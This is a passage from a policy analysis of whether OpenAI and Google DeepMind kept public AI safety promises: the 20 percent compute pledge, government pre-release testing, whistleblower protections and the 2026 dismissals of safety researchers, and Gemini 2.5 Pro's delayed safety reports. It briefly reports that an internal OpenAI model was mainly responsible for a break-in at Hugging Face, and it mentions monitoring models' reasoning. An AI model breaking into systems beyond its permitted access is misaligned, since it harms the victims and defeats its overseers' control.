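The update also comes closest to the documentation requested in the last question. OpenAI wrote it as a progress report on promises from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but it covers many of the same subjects as the White House commitments, including outside testing, security and payments to people who report flaws. The senators might not have learned much more from a fuller account, because some of the commitments require so little. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, told Transformer for its article *AI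 companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a reward scheme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

### What 20 percent meant

The compute pledge should have been the easiest promise to check, because it contained a number. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models and that researchers need for large experiments. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

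OpenAI, the senators and Kwon each worded the pledge differently:

- In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It described the new team as its main research bet and expected many other teams to contribute.
- The five senators asked whether OpenAI would "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety".
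- Kwon wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread across several years. He added that the company had always meant the pledge for safety work in general, and that it was upholding it.

The senators asked about a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, when the company had promised a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. They also widened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to "AI safety", which can cover almost anything that makes a product less harmful. Kwon kept the smaller amount from the announcement, adopted the wider purpose from the senators' question, and replaced four years with an unspecified number of years, all of which made the pledge easier to keep. A syndicated story carried by NDTV then described a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, so its readers would have thought the pledge much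 larger than the one Kwon had described.

How much this matters depends on how fast a company's compute grows. As an invented example, suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of compute a year, and that its total doubled every year after that. The table shows how much compute the pledge would require under four readings of it.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
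|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All of OpenAI's compute, for comparison* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* |
| 20 percent of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20 percent of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent of the July 2023 amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 percent of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

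The first reading requires 15 times as much compute as the last two, which come to little more than 1 percent of everything OpenAI would have used over the period. The senators' wording fits the first reading, while OpenAI's and Kwon's wording fits any of the other three. Under the last reading, the company could give safety researchers almost no compute until July 2026 without breaking its commitment.

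The answer also depends on which work counts. Suppose that in the first year the Superalignment team used one unit, while staff who test products and block harmful requests used 19. OpenAI has delivered its full 20 units if all safety work counts, but just one if the commitment covers only research on superintelligence.

People close to the team had puzzled over most of these readings. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. One source said it might have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

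On any of those readings, OpenAI never came close to providing the promised share, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's was far below 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets, and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals. The team did publish one notable paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left.

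The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but another said it had existed since the team began. Leike, who had led the team, backed the core of the story under his own name, writing that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The senators cited the article in a footnote to their first question.

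Kwon's assurance and Fortune's account can both be accurate, since he was describing safety work across the company and Fortune's sources were describing one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute. It supports him much less on how the compute would be used, because OpenAI had promised it for controlling superintelligence, which is different from testing current products. The company also turned down requests from the researchers it had called its main bet, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the pledge even if the total compute adds up.

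OpenAI is not known to have published a figure since. Its February 2025 update did not mention the pledge, although that document was about commitments made elsewhere. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of compute, on the oldest hardware. This is the only figure available and it comes from journalists, so it is stronger evidence that the share was small than of its exact size.

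In 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of risky training and tests added roughly 20 percent to the compute used to run the monitored models. This figure is easy to confuse with the 20 percent pledge, but it applies to only some of the company's activity, and the extra compute is used to supervise current models. OpenAI could still probably count it towards the pledge under Kwon's broad definition of safety.

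The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the pledge under its most lenient reading. The senators could have avoided most of this uncertainty by asking how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much the Superalignment team had used since. Even if OpenAI had evaded those questions, the evasion would have been obvious.

### Early access for the government

OpenAI's assurance on government testing was more cautious, and the company did more to fulfil it. The senators had asked it to commit its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to testing by US agencies before release, citing a Politico article about the British government's difficulty in getting companies to share unreleased models. Kwon did not make that commitment, but wrote that OpenAI was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested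 advanced models, early access to the next model. Altman posted much the same on X.

The institute announced the agreement on 29 August 2024, together with one for Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), the institute would get early access to major new models, evaluate their abilities and risks, and work with the companies to reduce those risks. The US institute and its British counterpart, now called AISI, evaluated OpenAI's next two major models, o1-preview and o1, and the US institute published its o1 results that December as a pre-deployment evaluation. Kwon had therefore accurately told senators where the talks were heading, and the government got what he described.

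Warren and Trahan had asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release. The announced terms included no such power, so OpenAI would still decide what to do if a government tester told it that a model was dangerous.

The testing continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that OpenAI had fixed them. In 2026 AISI tested the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to the August letter from Rep. Casar's office.

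By then the government's role had grown. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In 2024 senators had asked OpenAI to volunteer early access, and such requests were becoming hard for companies to refuse. Some senators now worried about how predictable the process was. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration in August that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework", and gave it 30 days to explain its current policy.

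Pre-deployment testing covers models that a company means to release, not internal research models like the one OpenAI says was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Neither the senators nor Kwon addressed this gap. Even if OpenAI fully kept its 2024 assurance, the government might never have seen that model.

### What the senators did next

The five senators are not known to have answered Kwon's letter, and they held no hearing on it as a group. The day after they sent their questions, Schatz met Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, to discuss the benefits and risks of AI, according to Brian Schatz's office (2024). The most detailed public follow-up to Kwon's reply came from Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who had not signed the original letter. They asked how capable a model had to be before it needed approval from OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which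 Kwon had mentioned without giving the threshold. They also asked for a list of every occasion on which a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures. They did not ask about Kwon's assurance on compute, which was the hardest to verify.

The five senators who signed the letter had some ways to pursue the matter. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee until Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and the question about foreign theft of OpenAI's models was close to the committee's work. If the committee took it up, it did so in private. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee that heard William Saunders criticise OpenAI in September 2024 was holding its own inquiry into AI. After January 2025, none of the signatories could set a committee's agenda.

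Altman appeared before Schatz's committee, Commerce, on 8 May 2025. The hearing was about American competitiveness, and senators and witnesses discussed export controls, data centres, energy and the workforce, among other subjects, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, opened by warning that even supposedly benign regulation could "choke innovation or adoption" (Tech Policy Press, *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*).

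Schatz wrote to OpenAI again in December 2025, when he and three other senators asked AI companies about model cards. According to a press release on the website Capitol Releases, their letters went to eight companies and cited reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves. The senators also asked for long-term research on how chatbots affect users' wellbeing.

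## Whether staff can tell legislators about safety lapses

Schatz and his colleagues also asked OpenAI in July 2024 whether its employees could raise concerns without punishment. The senators had a practical reason to ask, because their other questions depended largely on what staff had told journalists. Their letter, published by the Office of Sen. Schatz, lists five press reports on subjects from rushed tests to a hack of the company, and journalists had relied on current and former staff for most of them.

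Companies do not always disclose safety lapses themselves. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and reporters pursued the story, according to the August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024).

The letters of August 2026 began differently, because OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the break-ins themselves. But House members learned elsewhere that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives defended the pace of testing as necessary to meet the release schedule. OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to Casar on 31 August, and the members cited The New York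 Times for them, Constantin reported.

Insiders can also push legislators towards a bill. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, and people involved said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated it (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### What leaving OpenAI could cost

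Until May 2024, OpenAI routinely asked for lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. The penalty for breaking one was the loss of all vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. Because OpenAI's value was rising so fast, that equity could be most of what a person owned.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign its non-disparagement terms. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sam Altman said that in May the company had voided those terms and its right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. That may well be true, but the threat could have silenced many employees without OpenAI ever carrying it out.

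The senators also asked about a less obvious penalty, exclusion from share sales. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could usually sell them only at a tender offer, an occasional sale in which investors buy shares from employees. If OpenAI could choose who took part, it could leave a critic with valuable shares and no way to sell them, even while keeping a promise never to cancel anyone's equity.

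In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

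### The complaint to the SEC

One or more OpenAI insiders tried to use the law that did exist. They complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and on 1 July 2024 they wrote to its chairman to press for an immediate investigation. Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, called OpenAI's agreements "clear violations" of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law that protects people who report wrongdoing to the SEC. The insiders made four main allegations about the agreements:

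- The non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret, even if the terms were unlawful.
- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The second allegation matters most for oversight because employees who must ask permission before reporting their employer will probably never report it, and those who do ask identify themselves to the company. OpenAI replied in July that it had already made "important changes" to its departure process. The insiders still wanted the SEC to act, to deter other companies from imposing a similar "code of silence".

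Even a successful complaint would have protected only some disclosures, because securities law mainly concerns honesty towards investors, and a company can rush a safety test without deceiving them. The complaint did reach Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the insiders' letter to the chairman, and his office gave it to the press, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

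### Three sets of questions

The table shows how OpenAI responded when Schatz's group, Grassley (2024), and Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan asked about its staff. The ratings for the Schatz group are again based on press reports and the passages of Jason Kwon's reply that Warren and Trahan cited, along with Altman's statement on X. OpenAI may have told any of these legislators more in private.

| Question | OpenAI's public answer | Rating |
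|---|---|---|
| Schatz group, 2. Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except for some mutual agreements | Partly answered |
| Schatz group, 3. Will it remove other penalties, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It had voided its right to cancel vested equity; nothing known on tender offers | Partly answered |
| Schatz group, 4. How can staff raise concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | An anonymous "Integrity Line", open since March 2024; nothing known on cybersecurity | Partly answered |
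| Schatz group, 6. Does it follow the whistleblower rules it sets for suppliers, and who receives the reports? | Its handbook bans retaliation; nothing known on who receives reports | Partly answered |
| Grassley, 1. Has it removed the restrictive terms, and can he see the new ones? | Yes, but no text known | Partly answered |
| Grassley, 2. How many staff asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and did it let them? | None known | Not answered |
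| Grassley, 3. How many SEC investigations has it faced since 2023? | None known | Not answered |
| Warren and Trahan, 1. How many reports has the Integrity Line received, and did anyone who used it suffer for it? | None known | Not answered |
| Warren and Trahan, 2. Which applies if the handbook and an employee's contract conflict? | None known | Not answered |
| Warren and Trahan, 3. Can they see the messages telling staff about the changes? | None known | Not answered |

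NDTV (2024) reported that Kwon told the senators OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except in specific cases where the agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Such terms are a normal part of settlements, and the exception may cover only a few people. But those people are probably senior staff who negotiated their departures and would often have the most to tell a senator.

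Grassley's questions were better for finding out whether staff felt free to talk. If even one employee had asked OpenAI for permission to approach a federal agency, it would have shown that staff thought they needed it. On 19 and 29 July, his staff had also asked OpenAI for records. On 1 August, the day he wrote, his spokesperson said the company had not yet provided them, according to the Press Herald. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had updated its documents. A copy of the new agreement would have settled the matter, but neither side is known to have published one.

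In OpenAI's assurances, Kwon had cited the employee handbook, which says that staff may report to "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or an employee's signed contract took precedence, because an employee who relied on the handbook might still be in breach of contract if the two conflicted. A company can also usually change its handbook on its own, while changing a signed contract requires both sides to agree.

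The handbook's wording also leaves some doubt about Congress, because federal laws that define "agency" often exclude it. An employee who took a safety concern to a senator's office could not be sure that the handbook applied. OpenAI may never have meant to exclude Congress, but none of the three groups of legislators asked whether it did.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

In May 2025 Grassley and Schatz turned their separate inquiries into a joint bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists four other sponsors: Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley. Grassley's concern in 2024 had been disclosures to regulators. In the Office of Senator Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he argued that restrictive agreements were also discouraging disclosures to Congress.

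The bill would remove the doubt about whether workers can warn Congress. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation. The bill covers "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations, so workers could report some dangers that break no law.

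Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge that the bill already meets most of the standards for a strong law, but they warn that it could leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws and evaluators working under contract. Leaving out those evaluators would matter in a case like the Hugging Face investigation, where some of the best-informed people worked for METR and Redwood Research.

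California already has a narrower law. Since January 2026 it has protected safety staff at the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. It does not cover disclosures to private safety groups.

The federal bill went to the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it and is not known to have advanced since. Legisletter recorded no further action as of June 2026. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, which does not control the bill, so 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to Grassley's office. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

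Retaliation would be hard to prove even under a good law. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. A statute can shift some of the burden of proof to the employer, but a court would still have to decide why the employer fired the person.

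### The dismissals of 2026

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale that autumn. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies. In another statement, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

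OpenAI has not published the details. According to press reports, it checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has good reason to be strict, and disappearing messages make it hard to establish what someone has shared. Legislators want this kind of strictness too. In 2024 Schatz's group asked OpenAI how it stopped outsiders from stealing its models and research.

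The researchers deny that they ever shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues maintained that their outside contacts were part of their jobs, and each of them gave an account:

- Korbak worked with METR on an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing the rules. He said that the company had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
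- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and said that the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

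They also denied being the source for an article in The Information about OpenAI's plans for models that would be harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their own efforts to limit such models.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. OpenAI has not published the rules it relied on or said publicly what it thinks the researchers shared. The researchers' letter does not discuss the Signal chats, and if the messages have disappeared, it may be impossible to show what they contained. Both accounts could also be partly right, because someone can break an information rule while doing what they sincerely believe is their job, especially if the rule is new or unclear. This may be why the three asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

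The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. The researchers said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and newspapers have revealed a good deal since, though they depend on employees who are willing to talk.

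### The House letter of 29 October

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the case, with a deadline of 13 November. They described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group, though they acknowledged the company's explanation. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

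The deadline has passed, and no reply was public by early December 2026. OpenAI may have answered privately, and some of the members' questions concern personnel matters that companies rarely discuss in public. It could still have publicly answered the more general questions, such as what its rules on outside contacts are, without discussing the three.

The members asked for a new promise because OpenAI's 2024 assurances covered little of this case. The assurance on non-disparagement protects people who criticise the company. The three have criticised OpenAI in an open letter and on X, and the company is not known to have threatened their equity or taken them to court. William Saunders also criticised OpenAI before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, four months after the company dropped the old terms. OpenAI appears to have kept this assurance, which has some value for former employees.

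The handbook's protection for reports to government agencies did not apply either, since METR and Redwood are private organisations. OpenAI is not known to have told senators in 2024 that staff had a right to share confidential information with such groups, even for a good reason, and the senators did not ask for such a right.

Kwon had also assured the senators that OpenAI bans retaliation against employees who raise issues. OpenAI broke that assurance if it fired the three for voicing concerns, but not if it fired them for mishandling information. Only an investigation with access to the company's internal records could establish its motives.

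A more recent promise may be more relevant. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks before news of the dismissals broke, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Evaluators with that much access will need to talk freely with staff. If staff have to guess which conversations could get them fired, the evaluators will learn less, however many documents they can open.

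Casar and his colleagues could also ask the researchers themselves, who know what they shared and no longer work for OpenAI. The three probably still owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so they might not feel free to answer in full. A friendly subpoena could let them do so, but these House Democrats cannot issue one.

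## Whether Google DeepMind broke its Seoul commitments

The British complaint against Google DeepMind concerns what the company published about one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when. That makes it easier to check than OpenAI's dismissals, since most of the evidence on those is inside OpenAI. The documents suggest that Google DeepMind probably broke one Seoul commitment for about five months, by not explaining whether governments had helped to test the model. It seems to have followed the wording of the others, which required little, but to have fallen short of their purpose.

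### Five months of documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It advertised that the model beat rivals on standard tests by "meaningful margins". It published no safety report that day, and information about the testing came out in stages.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
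| 25 March | 0 | The model, with no safety report |
| 2 April | 8 | A statement to Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card, without results from its tests for dangerous abilities |
| 28 April | 34 | A longer card, with those results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | 45 | A revision of the longer card, covering a newer version of the model |
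| Late June | About 90 | A technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family |
| 29 August | 157 | The names of some outside testers, given to TIME |

Google dated the cards of 16 April and 9 May. It later replaced the 28 April card with the May card at the same web address, so the 28 April date comes from TIME magazine and from the organisers' background paper, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

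Google said the model card was delayed because the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company released experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card at the production launch. She said Google had already run its safety tests. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

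When the first card came, it gave little detail about safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, had about two of its seven numbered pages on safety. Google reported that the model broke its content rules less often than the older Gemini 1.5 Pro in automated tests, but not how often either model broke them. It listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for detecting dangerous abilities, but gave no results and did not mention outside testers. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

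The missing results were the most important ones. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google also sets an alert threshold well below each level, to warn it before a later model reaches that level. According to the May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 6 of the 8 easy ones, 11 of the 28 medium and 4 of the 12 hard. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, which is making serious attacks at least ten times cheaper, but still decided to test its models more often and speed up its protections.

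That was a sensible response to the finding, but the public learned of it only a month after the release. In the 16 April card, Google had described the model's main safety limitations as refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy".

### What Google promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's press release from the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. TIME's report on the British letter and Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both misdate it to February 2024. The mistake does not affect the complaint, since Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro ten months after the summit. The press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", so the laboratory cannot say that only its parent company made the promise.

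Google met the only commitment with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google DeepMind issued its first framework four days before the Seoul summit and published a second version on 4 February 2025.

Three other clauses matter for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The quotations below come from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a plain-text copy of the government's page:

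- **Assessing risk (clause I).** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models, "including before deploying that model or system". The words "as appropriate" qualify the promise to do so before and during training, but not the promise to do so before deployment. They appear again in the next part, under which assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
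- **Public transparency (clause VII).** Companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above". They may hold back information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".
- **Outside bodies (clause VIII).** Companies will "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" and academics help to assess the risks of their models.

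None of these clauses has a deadline, and the text does not define "deploying". It defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google therefore did not promise in Seoul to give its models to AISI. That promise was made at the earlier Bletchley Park summit, where four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, citing Politico, reported that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given AISI that access.

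### The letter and the reply

PauseAI UK published the letter on 29 August 2025, addressed to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from more than ten parties. Only 36 of them sit at Westminster, 14 as MPs and 22 in the House of Lords. The other 27 belong to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so they cannot question the ministers responsible for AISI. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign.

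The signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". They complained mainly that it had released the model without a safety report, that the card it then published had no substantive detail on outside evaluations, and that it had refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as AISI had taken part. They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, because a model that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They also feared that other companies would follow Google's example.

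They asked for three things. The ratings below cover what the company said in public in response.

| Request | Google DeepMind's public answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Define "deployment" so that any publicly accessible model counts | None known | Not answered |
| Publish a specific timeline for safety reports on all future models | None known | Not answered |
| For each release, name the government agencies and outside groups that test the model, and give the dates | Named AISI and three other testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said that AISI received it after release | Partly answered |

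Google DeepMind responded through journalists, and PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis. A spokesperson told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting. The company also told TIME it had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

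The same spokesperson described checks by AISI as "part of our development process", which most readers would take to mean that AISI tested the model before its public release. The company acknowledged to TIME that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after 25 March. The statement is accurate only if development continued after the release. It arguably did, because Google was still revising the model in May, but the wording was misleading.

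Google had already promised, in both cards, to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family became generally available. The signatories wanted a different timeline, because Google alone decides when a model stops being a preview.

### Testing before release

Google probably kept to the wording of the clause on assessing risk. It says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, nobody has shown otherwise, and the signatories did not claim that the model was untested. Google can also argue that outside evaluations were not "appropriate" for an experimental release. Even PauseAI, in its background paper, claimed only that Google had broken the "spirit" of this clause.

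Google DeepMind did break the spirit of its commitments. An outside evaluation can affect the decision to release a model only if the results arrive before that decision, and AISI did not have the model in time. Google has not said whether Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had it earlier. AISI's findings could still have influenced later versions, which is of some value, but by then hundreds of millions of people already had access to the first one.

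The signatories could also have asked when Google ran its frontier safety tests on this model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported the company's account of its pre-release testing. In that account, Google named development and assurance evaluations, which mostly concern ordinary content rules, and did not mention the framework. In the April card, Google listed framework tests among those it had run "prior to release", but it wrote that card for the mid-April "preview" release. In the later card, it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

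Google may therefore have relied partly on its predecessor's results when it released the model in March. Its framework allows this to some extent. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. But the framework also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in ability, and Google was advertising such a jump. The documents do not show whether the frontier tests came after 25 March. If they did, it would be hard to say that Google had fully assessed the model before deploying it.

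### Publishing late

The signatories were right that Google published the results late, but the clause on public transparency set no deadline. Google eventually published them, so it kept to the clause's wording, much as OpenAI had kept to the White House commitments despite publishing GPT-4o's system card late.

The exceptions in the clause do not excuse the delay. They cover information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and Google cited neither. It relied on the word "experimental", which does not appear in the Seoul text. Google later weakened that argument in a footnote to the May card, where it explained that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in April was the experimental release of 25 March under a different name. Google had therefore withheld a card in March on the grounds that the model was experimental, then published one three weeks later for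 what was apparently the same model.

Public transparency is meant to let people judge a model's risks while they are deciding whether to use it, or while a government is deciding whether to worry about it. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Google had done some testing, but the public had no way to know what the tests had found.

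The White House commitments might have given the signatories a better case, because Google had agreed to include its safety evaluations in its public reports, even those for dangerous abilities where it could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered. A first model card with no such results is much harder to reconcile with the White House promise than with the vaguer Seoul one. But Google made the White House promise to an American president who had since left office, and British parliamentarians could more naturally invoke a text that their own government had negotiated.

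### Silence about outside testers

Google's defence is weakest on the clause about outside bodies. The qualifier "if at all" lets a company report that nobody from outside took part, but the company must still say whether anyone did. In early April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether it had submitted the model to AISI or its US counterpart. Google did not mention outside testers in the first model card. In the longer one, it mentioned them without naming them and, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, reported "solely on internal evaluations". According to PauseAI, the later technical reports did not name the testers either.

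Google could not have relied on the exception for risk and commercial secrets, because that exception is part of the clause on public transparency. Disclosing the names also seems unlikely to have done harm, since Google gave them to TIME in August.

PauseAI called this an explicit violation, which slightly overstates the case. The clause concerns how outsiders help assess a company's "AI models and systems", so a general account of the company's practice might be enough, without naming the outsiders for each release. Google had openly given earlier Gemini models to AISI. Unlike the clause on transparency, this one doesn't require the explanation to be public, so explaining privately to governments might satisfy it.

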